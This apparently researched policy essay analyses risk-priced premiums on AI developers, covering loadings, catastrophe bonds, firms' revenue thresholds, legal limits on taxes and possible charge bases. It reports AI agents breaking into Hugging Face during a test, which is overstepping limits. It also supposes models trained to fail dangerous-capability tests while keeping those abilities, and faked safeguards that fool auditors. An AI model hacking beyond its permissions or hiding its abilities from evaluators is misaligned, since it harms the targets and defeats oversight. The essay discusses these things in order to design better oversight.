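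Smaller incidents might provide some evidence of whether experts underestimate risk. If experts predicted 10 serious incidents in a year and 15 occurred, a 50% loading would be easier to defend, although experts who underestimate common failures may not underestimate rare ones by the same factor. Officials could also set the premium too high, because the public would blame them for a disaster but few people would notice if the premium stopped a developer from building a useful system.

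### The value of waiting

Waiting can be worthwhile even when a project's benefits exceed its expected harm, because developers can postpone a release but nobody can undo a catastrophe.

Suppose a system is worth $12 billion, and its chance of causing the $10 trillion catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%. A year of research would reveal which. If the developer releases the system now, society gains $2 billion on average, because the expected harm is $10 billion. Waiting a year loses a tenth of the benefits, so a safe system would then be worth $10.8 billion. If the system turns out to be dangerous, its expected harm is $20 billion, so nobody should release it. Waiting is therefore worth $5.4 billion on average, $3.4 billion more than releasing it now.

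This doesn't necessarily require a loading. If the government will update the premium after the research, the developer faces the same choice as society between $2 billion now and an average of $5.4 billion later, so it should wait. But if it expects a rival to take the market in the meantime, it will take the $2 billion now.

A fixed loading of $3.4 billion on any release during that year would make every developer under the scheme wait. The loading should end when the research does. It would also have no purpose if nobody learned anything from the delay, for example because people could find out how dangerous the system was only by using it.

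### What a loading can cost

An unjustified loading stops useful systems. At expected loss, the developer of the $8 billion project keeps $2 billion after paying for the safety work and the premium. With a 50% loading it would lose $500 million, and with a fixed $5 billion loading it would lose $3 billion. Either loading would stop the project, and society would lose the $2 billion.

The loss is greater if other people benefit from the system without paying for it. Trout cites these benefits as a reason to keep premiums affordable. If the $8 billion project also gave outsiders $5 billion in benefits, stopping it would cost society $7 billion.

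Loading can also move work to less careful firms. If the careful developer gives up the $8 billion project, a foreign developer that owes no premium might build the same system without the safety work. Expected harm would then rise from $5 billion to $10 billion. Among developers that do pay, a risk-priced premium favours the careful ones, and a 50% loading increases their advantage from $5 billion to $7.5 billion. But a higher premium also gives customers and investors more reason to go to developers beyond the government's reach.

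Another objection is that officials may present a policy choice as a scientific estimate. Nordhaus makes a similar criticism of Weitzman, who estimated how much the planet might warm by averaging the pessimistic ends of the ranges in 22 climate studies. Nordhaus points out that this exaggerates the uncertainty unless all the studies use the same data. In his example, one study has ten observations and another has 10,000, and averaging their margins of error gives a result about 18 times as large as combining the data properly. An official who averaged experts' worst-case probabilities would also add a loading, probably without noticing.

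These additions multiply. If the experts who estimate the probability, the economists who value the harm and the ministry that sets the rate each add 50% for caution, the premium will be almost 3.4 times expected loss. A government could avoid this by asking for unloaded estimates and publishing any loading separately, with the reason for it. Legislators could then reject the loading without disputing the estimate.

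### How investors price catastrophes

Private markets routinely charge much more than expected loss for catastrophe cover. For example, an insurer can sell catastrophe bonds to protect itself against hurricanes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, the insurer takes some or all of the money in the fund. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

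The *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* from Artemis (2026), a trade publication that tracks these bonds, divides the spread by the expected loss. The spread is the part of the payment that rewards investors for taking the risk, so a ratio of 2 means a 100% loading. The ratios for new bonds in the table below come from this report. The whole-market ratios are calculated from spreads and expected losses published by Artemis (2026), which also provides the averages for the bonds that the insurer Beazley sold to cover cyberattacks.

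| Bonds | Price divided by expected loss |
|---|---|
| New bonds, second quarter of 2023 | 4.82 |
| New bonds, second quarter of 2025 | 3.14 |
| New bonds, second quarter of 2026 | 2.29 |
| Whole market, end of August 2025 | 2.7 |
| Whole market, end of August 2026 | 2.0 |
| Beazley's cyber bonds, 2024 | 10.71 |
| Beazley's cyber bonds, 2026 | 6.84 |

Much of the change reflects supply and demand. The ratio for new bonds more than halved between 2023 and 2026 as reinsurance became cheaper and investors competed for the bonds. Evans reports that spreads continued to fall in October (*Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, 2026) and November (*Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*, 2026).

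Investors charge more relative to expected loss when risks are rare or unfamiliar. Some of the new bonds with expected losses below 1% a year had ratios of spread to expected loss above 10, while those with the highest spreads averaged just under 2. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports the view of AM Best, a rating agency, that investors still charge extra because cyber bonds are new. AM Best suggests that this extra charge may have shrunk partly because the insurers explained their models and customers' risks more openly.

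Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose similar bonds for AI developers in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). They assume an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money a year and a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6. Investors would receive the expected loss plus 4 to 6 times that amount, or 10–14% a year. Artemis instead divides the whole payment by the expected loss, which would give a ratio of 5 to 7.

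Reti and Weil suggest that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year. The total of $50 million would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover, with an expected payout of only $7 million to $10 million a year. They think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Each developer's payment would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices, so safer developers would pay less.

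The high price would strengthen that incentive, because a developer that improved safety would save several times the resulting reduction in the investors' expected loss. But $500 million of bonds would cover only 1/20,000 of the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe, so a price of 5 to 7 times the expected payout would still be far too low to deter it.

Investors have reasons to charge more than expected loss, but these don't apply to a government setting a Pigouvian tax. Investors want a return on the money they set aside for payouts, and a government that charges for the harm of extinction needs no such fund. Trout notes that insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, probably to avoid a winner's curse of their own, since the insurer that most underestimates a risk tends to offer the lowest price and win the customer. A government running a compulsory scheme doesn't face this problem because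 it has no competitors.

Investors' and society's reasons for wanting a premium above expected loss overlap when a disaster would make everyone poorer. Reti and Weil expect an AI catastrophe to depress the shares of AI companies, so investors would lose money on the bonds just as their other investments fell. Society also has reason to dislike losses when people are already poorer. Investors can reduce their exposure by betting against technology shares, as Reti and Weil suggest, but society as a whole cannot.

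Reti and Weil add that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors disliked a new product, distrusted the contract or already owned too many AI shares. None of these investor concerns would make a catastrophe more likely, so a government should not copy the market's loading into its premium. At 5 to 7 times expected loss, the developer's $10 billion premium would become $50 billion to $70 billion, and the developer would have a reason to spend at least $25 billion on a precaution that prevented $5 billion of harm.

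## What happens when the charge exceeds a developer's revenue?

If the government copied the bond market's loading, the developer in the example would owe at least $50 billion, about OpenAI's annual revenue, and a premium that large can work as a ban.

The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe at which expected harm equals everything a developer earns from its customers:

break-even probability = annual revenue ÷ value of the harm.

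A developer with $50 billion of annual revenue has a break-even probability of 0.5% a year for a $10 trillion catastrophe. At any higher probability, a premium equal to the expected loss would exceed its revenue, so it could not pay the premium from sales even if it had no other costs. If the government charged for each training run instead of each year, the relevant revenue would be what the resulting model earns over its lifetime.

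### Thresholds for the leading developers

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and $17 billion for the third quarter. By the end of October, sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That figure extends a short period's sales over a whole year, so it is partly a forecast. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that Anthropic warned its growth may slow sharply.

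OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on anonymous sources, that the company's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November. SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, had AI revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. But *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) explains that this includes revenue from renting computers to Anthropic and Google. *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026) gives Google's parent company $127.58 billion of revenue in the same quarter, including $30.71 billion from Google Cloud. Neither figure separates out the revenue from Google's AI models.

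The table multiplies the quarterly figures for SpaceX and Alphabet by four and values each life at $10 million.

| Business | Annual revenue | $10 trillion catastrophe | Death of every American | Death of everyone on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI division | $30 billion | 0.3% | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.5% | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 0.8% | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 1 million |
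| Google Cloud | $123 billion | 1.2% | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 680,000 |
| All of Alphabet | $510 billion | 5.1% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 160,000 |

These thresholds depend on a company's size and don't measure its safety. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, so the level of risk at which the charge would exceed its revenue was also 12 times as high, regardless of how dangerous its models had become.

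Anthropic's threshold for American lives falls between the two earlier readings of its "low" risk rating. The premium would be more than four times the company's revenue under the higher reading and less than half a percent of revenue under the lower one. The company's survival could therefore depend on which reading an official chose.

### Paying from capital

A developer can spend more than it earns until its money runs out. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, and the company reportedly expects to use up $45 billion this year. At that rate, the $130 billion would last nearly three years, or about 16 months if OpenAI also owed a $50 billion annual premium.

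After that, a developer needs profits or investors who expect them. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, a rate of about $3.9 billion a year. The premium would reach that amount at a risk of about 1 in 870,000 of killing every American, a twentieth of the risk at which it would equal Anthropic's revenue. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented $5 billion of expensive computing at short notice. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in its last quarter, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. With those losses, neither company could pay any premium out of profit.

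Developers could probably pay more than their current profits suggest, because they spend heavily on future models and could spend less. They could also raise prices if all their competitors owed similar premiums, but competition from developers that owed nothing would make this harder. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

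A premium has more influence on whether a developer goes ahead if it is announced before the developer signs contracts it can't cancel. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It would owe whatever part of this it can't cancel even if it stopped selling models, so it would have reason to continue as long as sales covered the premium and the costs it could still avoid.

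Alphabet could draw on its other businesses for years to pay a premium that would bankrupt OpenAI. Its operating income was $40.58 billion in a single quarter. It would have reason to pay only if it expected AI to add more to its profits than the premium took away, but it could wait much longer for those profits than OpenAI could. High premiums might therefore leave frontier AI to a few very rich companies.

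### When the developer should stop

A developer's inability to pay the premium is not in itself an argument against it. An AI system that does more expected harm than good should stop operating, and a premium equal to its expected loss would stop it. Economists have modelled a case in which the best tax on a harmful system takes all its revenue.

However, revenue is a poor measure of whether a developer should close. It overstates what the developer adds, because the chips, electricity and engineers the developer pays for could have produced something else. It also leaves out consumer surplus, which is what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and any benefits to non-customers, such as patients who receive a drug that scientists found with AI. The premium should stop a project only if expected harm exceeds the developer's operating gain plus these other benefits.

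Those benefits would have to be very large to justify a system with $340 billion of expected harm. Anthropic's operating costs have roughly matched its revenue in 2026, so for each dollar of its sales, other people would have to gain about $4.20 beyond the value they pay for. Gains that large are possible for a technology that speeds up science, but they would be hard to prove.

### A useful system that cannot pay

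In the $10 trillion example, suppose the developer would gain $4 billion from operating, before paying for safety or the premium. Users would gain $6 billion more than they pay. Safety work costing $1 billion would halve the risk, leaving a premium of $5 billion.

Developer's result: $4 billion − $1 billion − $5 billion = −$2 billion.

Society's result: $4 billion + $6 billion − $1 billion − $5 billion = $4 billion.

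The developer gives up the project, and society loses the $4 billion it would have gained. More safety work might not help. Even with the $3 billion of safety work that was best in the earlier example, the developer would lose $250 million.

The next table compares the government's options if only the first $1 billion of safety work is available. Premiums and subsidies move money between the developer and the government, so they don't count as gains or losses to society.

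| Government's response | What the developer does | Developer's result | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the ban | Does not build | $0 | $0 |
| Cap the premium at $3 billion | Builds without safety work | Gains $1 billion | $0 |
| Charge half of expected harm | Builds with safety work | Gains $0.5 billion | Gains $4 billion |
| Charge in full and pay a $6 billion subsidy | Builds with safety work | Gains $4 billion | Gains $4 billion |
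| Defer the full premium, with certain payment | Does not build | $0 | $0 |
| Take the full premium in shares | Does not build | $0 | $0 |

Accepting the ban deprives society of a useful system, but it preserves the incentive to make AI safer. A developer that brought the combined cost of safety and the premium below $4 billion could start building.

A cap removes that pressure. The developer owes $3 billion whether or not it does the safety work, so it skips the work, and the extra harm cancels all the benefits of the system. No other cap would work here, because the developer can stay in business only if the cap is below $4 billion, but the safety work pays for itself only if the cap is above $6 billion. A cap set at a percentage of revenue has the same flaw, because a developer that reaches it in effect pays a tax on sales.

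Charging half the expected harm works better, because the safety work still saves the developer $2.5 billion. But the developer would reject any precaution that cost more than half the harm it prevented. The discount would also allow a project with the same $4 billion operating gain but no extra benefit to users to go ahead, earning its developer $500 million and costing society $2 billion.

A separate subsidy for users' benefits keeps the full $5 billion reward for safety work. Farquhar and colleagues' pricing scheme for dangerous biology experiments also prices risk separately from the judgment about benefits. A subsidy of just over $2 billion would keep this developer in business, but it must not rise with the premium, or it would refund the cost of carelessness. Measuring what users gain is difficult, since no developer has a reason to give a low estimate.

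Deferral helps a developer that is short of cash now but will be profitable later. If the developer is certain to pay the $5 billion with interest, its incentives stay the same, and it still rejects a project that loses $2 billion after the charge. If it has only a 50% chance of surviving to pay, the debt costs it $2.5 billion on average, and it goes ahead with the project. Deferral would therefore give the biggest effective discount to the companies most likely to fail, which recreates the judgment-proof problem that the premium was supposed to solve. The government could reduce this problem by demanding collateral or a claim that ranks ahead of other creditors.

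Paying in shares also saves the developer cash. If safety work reduces the charge from $10 billion to $5 billion in new shares, the developer's owners keep the full $5 billion saving. The government's stake has to vary with risk, because taking 10% of every developer regardless of risk would raise money without making any of them more careful.

At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Landymore gives for Anthropic, a $340 billion premium paid in equity would give the government about 23% of the company. If the premium and valuation stayed the same each year, the government would own more than half after three years. It would then have a large financial interest in the growth of a company whose dangers it was supposed to price impartially.

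Deferring the premium or paying it in shares therefore suits developers that lack the cash to pay it but whose projects are worth more to them than the premium. A project that loses money at the full premium needs a discount or a subsidy, which the government should grant only if it has good evidence of the project's wider benefits.

### The German nuclear study

Three weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Günther, Karau and colleagues (2011), in *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks*, estimated the cost of full liability cover for German reactors. They did the study at Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance research company, for a renewable energy federation. They put the average cost of a nuclear disaster at €6,090 billion, but the law required operators to have only €2.5 billion of cover.

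If operators built up the full sum over 100 years, the price of nuclear electricity would rise by €0.139 to €2.36 per kilowatt-hour. If they built it up over ten years, the price would rise by €3.96 to €67.30 per kilowatt-hour.

This range reflects how long plants have to build up the fund and, it appears, how many plants share it, rather than the chance of an accident. At 2% interest, the study's annual payment of €19.5 billion per plant grows to about €6,090 billion in a century. Reaching the same total in ten years requires annual payments more than 28 times as large. Within each period, the highest price is 17 times the lowest. Germany had 17 reactors, so the lower prices appear to assume that all of them share one fund.

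These figures measure the cost of filling a fund, which can be much greater than expected loss. A premium of €19.5 billion would equal expected loss only if each plant had about a 1-in-310 chance of disaster every year. At that rate, Germany's 17 plants would have a disaster about every 18 years. If the annual chance were 1 in 100,000, expected loss would be €61 million per plant, or less than one cent per kilowatt-hour.

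Preiss, Wissel and colleagues (2013) at the University of Stuttgart, in *Die Risiken der Kernenergie in Deutschland im Vergleich mit Risiken anderer Stromerzeugungstechnologien*, instead define the cost of accidents as expected loss per kilowatt-hour. A recent Swiss estimate, in economiesuisse's *Study shows in figures for the first time* (2026), puts the premium for new reactors at less than one ten-thousandth of a centime per kilowatt-hour. Even the lowest Leipzig figure is more than 100,000 times as high. Newer reactor designs may account for part of the difference, but a Swiss business federation commissioned the Swiss study, and the sponsors of both that study and the Leipzig one had an interest in the answer.

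Günther and colleagues still make a good case that existing cover would pay for only a small part of a disaster, leaving the rest to the state or the public. Filling a fund quickly makes sense if the aim is to have money ready for victims. But used as a charge for risk, the same payments could close a plant whose benefits far exceed its expected harm. To have $10 trillion ready for an AI catastrophe within ten years, a government would have to collect about $900 billion a year at 2% interest, even if the expected harm were only $10 billion a year.

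### Does a lack of insurance amount to a ban?

Companies may also have to stop an activity because no insurer will cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited". Its example is from 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most tankers stopped taking the oil.

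The paper is about businesses that use AI. State officials have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI harms from corporate policies. CSIS worries that insurers are becoming unelected regulators with no duty to consider the public interest. But it also points out that legislation is often too slow, and that cyber insurers set practical security standards while Congress debated them for decades.

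CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Both companies still operate because nobody requires them to have catastrophe cover. A compulsory premium would impose that requirement. A developer that found the government's premium too high could not switch providers, as it could with private insurance, without leaving the country.

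### Taxes, penalties and open bans

American courts have had to decide when a charge stops being a tax and becomes a penalty. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on interstate trade in goods made with child labour. Congress then imposed a tax of 10% of annual net profits on companies that employed children. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court struck down the tax too, calling it a penalty. The Court noted that a company owed the same 10% whether it employed one child for a day or hundreds for a year, that it owed nothing if it did not know the child was underage, and that the Labor Department helped enforce the tax.

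The Court reached the opposite result in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned a payment Congress required from people without health insurance. Congress had called the payment a penalty, but five justices upheld it as a tax. The payment could never exceed the price of insurance, so people could reasonably choose to pay it instead of buying insurance. It did not depend on knowing wrongdoing, and the tax authority collected it. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that a charge could become too punitive to count as a tax, but did not say at what point.

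A risk-priced premium has some features of a tax, since it rises with expected harm and does not depend on guilt. It would look more like a penalty if developers could not realistically pay it, or if a safety agency enforced it. A high rate alone might not make it unlawful. In *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a tax of $100 an ounce on marijuana transfers to unregistered buyers, even though the tax was meant to discourage those transfers.

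The distinction matters less for AI than it did for child labour in 1922, because the Court has since read Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly. Congress could probably forbid the sale of a dangerous AI system, or make paying the premium a condition of selling one. In *NFIB*, five justices concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress force people into a market, but a developer selling AI models is already in one.

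If Congress wants to stop a system, an open ban may be more accountable than a prohibitive premium, because legislators would have to declare the system too dangerous and defend that judgment to voters. A premium could have the same effect without anyone admitting to a ban, simply because the government used the average of expert risk estimates instead of the median. Based on the earlier survey of ten experts, Anthropic would owe 4% of its revenue under the median and 42 times its revenue under the average.

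Unlike a ban, a price lets a developer return to the market as soon as it becomes safe enough to afford the premium, without persuading anyone to repeal a law. Congress could keep this advantage while requiring a public decision whenever a premium exceeded, say, half of a developer's revenue. Elected officials would then have to decide whether to let the premium stop the system, subsidise the system's benefits or grant a discount, and give their reasons.

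## Should the charge fall on compute, capability or deployment?

To bill developers for risk, a government needs a charge base, the quantity it uses to calculate what each one owes. Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe directly, so the government has to measure something else and convert it into dollars.

The base for the charge should rise and fall with the risk, the government should be able to measure it, and developers should be able to lower it only by lowering the risk. A base that tracks risk well can stop doing so once developers are charged on it. Britain once taxed houses by their number of windows, which was a reasonable guide to the owner's wealth until owners bricked up windows to reduce the tax.

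Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set similar tests for a different policy, a limit on the computing power that AI companies use to make models more capable. They point out that counting everything a company does would pass all their tests. But a company would then gain nothing by moving chips from capability research to safety research. A very broad tax base is hard to evade but gives developers fewer ways to lower their bill by being careful.

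### Compute

Training compute is the easiest base to measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job their chips run, including who ran it, what it was for and how long it took. It argues that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. A 6% error on a $10 billion bill is $600 million, which is small compared with the hundredfold disagreements about the probability of a catastrophe.

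A given amount of compute produces more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. If the charge were proportional to operations and came to $10 billion for today's model, the charge for an equally dangerous model would fall to $1.7 billion next year and $280 million the year after.

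A fixed threshold can fail even sooner. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that this total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures also include reinforcement learning. Another forum user replied that the company's largest models may still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Even so, a charge that started at that threshold would have collected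 nothing on most of the year's Claude models.

Lawmakers expected the definition to become outdated, so the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates. But a compute threshold low enough to include all the 2026 Claude models would also include older, much weaker models trained with just as much compute.

Trout's per-run fee is based on effective compute, which is meant to solve this problem because the agency raises the efficiency factor as algorithms improve. But companies keep their best methods secret. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have usually been too high, which suggests that outsiders underestimated Anthropic's efficiency. A developer whose methods were three times as efficient as the official factor implied would pay a third of what it should. To correct the factor, the agency would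 have to test the model's capability, and it could then charge for capability directly.

Training compute also leaves out what happens when people use a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that risk depends partly on the computing power used to run a system and on its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A developer could train a smaller model, pay a lower charge, and recover some of the lost ability by letting the model reason for longer.

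Jones's suggested tax on AI chips would cover both training and use, and the government could collect it from a few chip sellers. But it would tax dangerous and harmless uses equally. At a rate of 50%, a developer that bought $10 billion of chips would owe $5 billion whether it used them to train a dangerous model or to make cartoons, and spending $1 billion on safeguards would not reduce the tax. Companies might also build their data centres elsewhere. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes this as a risk of taxing the electricity and water that data centres use.

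Economists often object to taxing inputs because firms switch to untaxed substitutes, even wasteful ones. AI developers can substitute better algorithms for chips, so a compute charge would give them a reason to find ways to build the same systems with less hardware. If those methods leaked, smaller groups that no government was watching could build dangerous systems too.

### Data, and the firms that come second

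Sammet and Wale, in a proposal they wrote for a hackathon on slowing AI progress, would tax training data instead. A flat tax on data would hit medical research that uses large sets of images, so they multiply the amount of data by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In the simplest version,

tax = rate × number of parameters × bytes of new training data.

At the illustrative rate in one proposal, the original ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion, or 200 times the cost of training it. A small model that detects skin cancer would owe very little.

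The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the same product, so this is close to a compute tax and has the same weaknesses. A developer could also lower its bill by discarding repetitive text, which might leave the model just as dangerous.

A reader of the proposal raised an objection that applies to any charge with the same rate per unit. A carbon tax works because 1,000 motorists do about 1,000 times as much harm as one. With AI, the first company to reach a new level of capability may add much more risk than the companies that follow. Suppose the leader adds $10 billion of expected harm and a follower with a model of the same size adds $1 billion. A single rate that raised the correct total of $11 billion would charge each company $5.5 billion, which is $4.5 billion too little for the leader and too much for the follower.

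One reader suggested taxing only new models with at least, say, 30% as many parameters as the leading model. The levy would increase with a model's size above that threshold, and the threshold would change with the size of the leading model. But parameter count is still a poor guide to capability, and models behind the leader do not always add less risk than the leader does.

### Capability

A capability charge would depend on what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen, break into computer systems or evade human oversight. Better algorithms that reach the same capability with less compute would not lower the charge.

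The government could try to measure capability with pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. A charge based on pretraining loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, but only in pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a charge on loss would not have reflected it.

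Developers could also raise a model's measured loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to a letter that appears regularly in ordinary text. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, and it may be unclear whether some changes to training count as cheating.

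Tests of the finished model would include the effects of reinforcement learning, but a test stops registering improvement once models score near its maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that AI companies used for years, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. The practical limit is about 93%, because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A charge based on MMLU would have stopped rising while models kept improving.

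*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how an index can combine many tests by placing models and tests on a common scale, so that harder tests can be added without starting again. But two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in what they know about pathogens, so the government would need separate tests for each dangerous ability. Those tests are less mature. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

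Charging for test results would make capability harder to measure. Developers usually want high scores because they attract customers, but if a high score on a test of dangerous abilities cost $1 billion, a developer might train its model to fail the test without removing the ability. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give a model some extra training to reveal any abilities the developer has hidden. A developer could also lower the score by making the model safer, for example by leaving dangerous virology out of the training data.

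Even perfect tests of capability would not reflect most safeguards. The developer in the earlier examples can halve a $10 billion expected harm by spending $1 billion on safety work. If that work consists of protecting the model from theft and monitoring its behaviour, the model remains just as capable, so the charge stays the same.

### Deployment

A charge could instead depend on how much people use a system, measured by revenue, users or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Misuse and accidents become more likely as more people use a system. The developer would also keep paying after release. Developers already count tokens to bill their customers.

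Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax for a different purpose. It is meant to replace revenue that governments may lose if AI takes over people's jobs, and to let countries tax AI used within their borders even if the models run abroad. The tax would be a percentage of the bill for tokens. Cloud companies would check the token counts, because developers could misreport them.

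Several features that suit a revenue tax would work badly in a risk charge. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. Someone asking for a recipe at home would therefore pay the tax, but a power company using an AI agent to run its grid would not. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, a developer that halved its prices and doubled its sales would owe the same amount for twice as much use. A fixed charge per token would create another problem, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one model or language than in another.

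Some of the greatest dangers involve no sale. A thief who copied a model's weights, the file of values that training produces, could run the model without buying tokens. A developer that published the weights might earn nothing from them, although anyone could then remove the safeguards. Irwin and colleagues list models that users run themselves as an unsolved problem for their tax.

Developers also use powerful models internally, sometimes before releasing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that no customer was using broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A government could extend the charge to internal use, but this would turn it into a tax on the compute that runs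 models.

### Combining capability with safeguards

The table applies these charges to four invented systems with a total expected harm of $25 billion. The first three are equally capable, but only one has good safeguards, and it took twice as many operations to train as each of the others. Annual sales are $30 billion, $15 billion, nothing and $5 billion, in the order shown. Each charge has a single rate, set to raise $25 billion from the four systems.

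| System | Expected harm | Compute charge | Revenue charge | Capability charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Unguarded model | $10 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Unguarded model for internal use | $10 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $8.3 billion |
| Harmless video generator | $0 | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $0 |

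The capability charge comes closest, but the guarded model still pays as much as the unguarded ones. A two-part charge can correct this:

charge = base rate for capability × (1 − discount for verified safeguards).

The base rate is the expected harm from a model of that capability without safeguards, here $10 billion. If auditors confirm that one developer's safeguards halve the risk, the developer gets a 50% discount and owes $5 billion. The charge is $10 billion for each of the two unguarded models and zero for the video generator, so the charge for every system equals its expected harm.

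The government would charge developers every year for each dangerous model they hold, whether or not they have released it. The charge would therefore cover the risks of internal use and theft, and a developer whose security got worse would lose its security discount. A developer that published a model's weights would get no discount for safeguards that users could remove.

The discount does not have to be exact, because the safety work costs $1 billion and any discount above 10% makes it worth doing. The greater danger is that developers will fake their safeguards. Suppose a convincing fake costs $100 million and, if auditors accept it, earns the same $5 billion reduction. Real safety work leaves the developer $4 billion better off, so the fake is less profitable if auditors accept it less than 82% of the time, even with no penalty for getting caught. But if real safeguards cost $4 billion,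 they leave the developer only $1 billion better off, and auditors would have to accept fakes less than 22% of the time. To encourage expensive safeguards, the government would need much better auditors or heavy fines.

Outside experts have begun to get the access this would require. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety practices and see much of what its own risk teams see. But the public may not be able to check their work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative because it might have helped competitors. They also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible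 interpretations. Two honest auditors could therefore recommend different discounts, and with a $10 billion base rate, each percentage point of discount would be worth $100 million.

### Models built just below the line

Charging nothing below a certain level of capability and a fixed amount above it would be simpler, but can make the result much worse. Suppose the government scores dangerous capability from 0 to 100. Without safeguards, expected harm rises by $500 million for each point above 50, so it is $9.5 billion at 69 and $10.5 billion at 71. The government charges nothing below 70 and $10 billion from 70 upwards, with the same discount for safeguards.

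A developer planning a model that would score 71 could do the $1 billion of safety work and pay a $5 billion charge, for a total of $6 billion. Or it could stop at 69, below the threshold, and pay nothing. Unless the two extra points are worth more than $6 billion to it, it will stop at 69. It will also skip the safety work, because it has no charge to reduce. Expected harm is then $9.5 billion, almost twice the $5.25 billion expected from the more capable model with safeguards.

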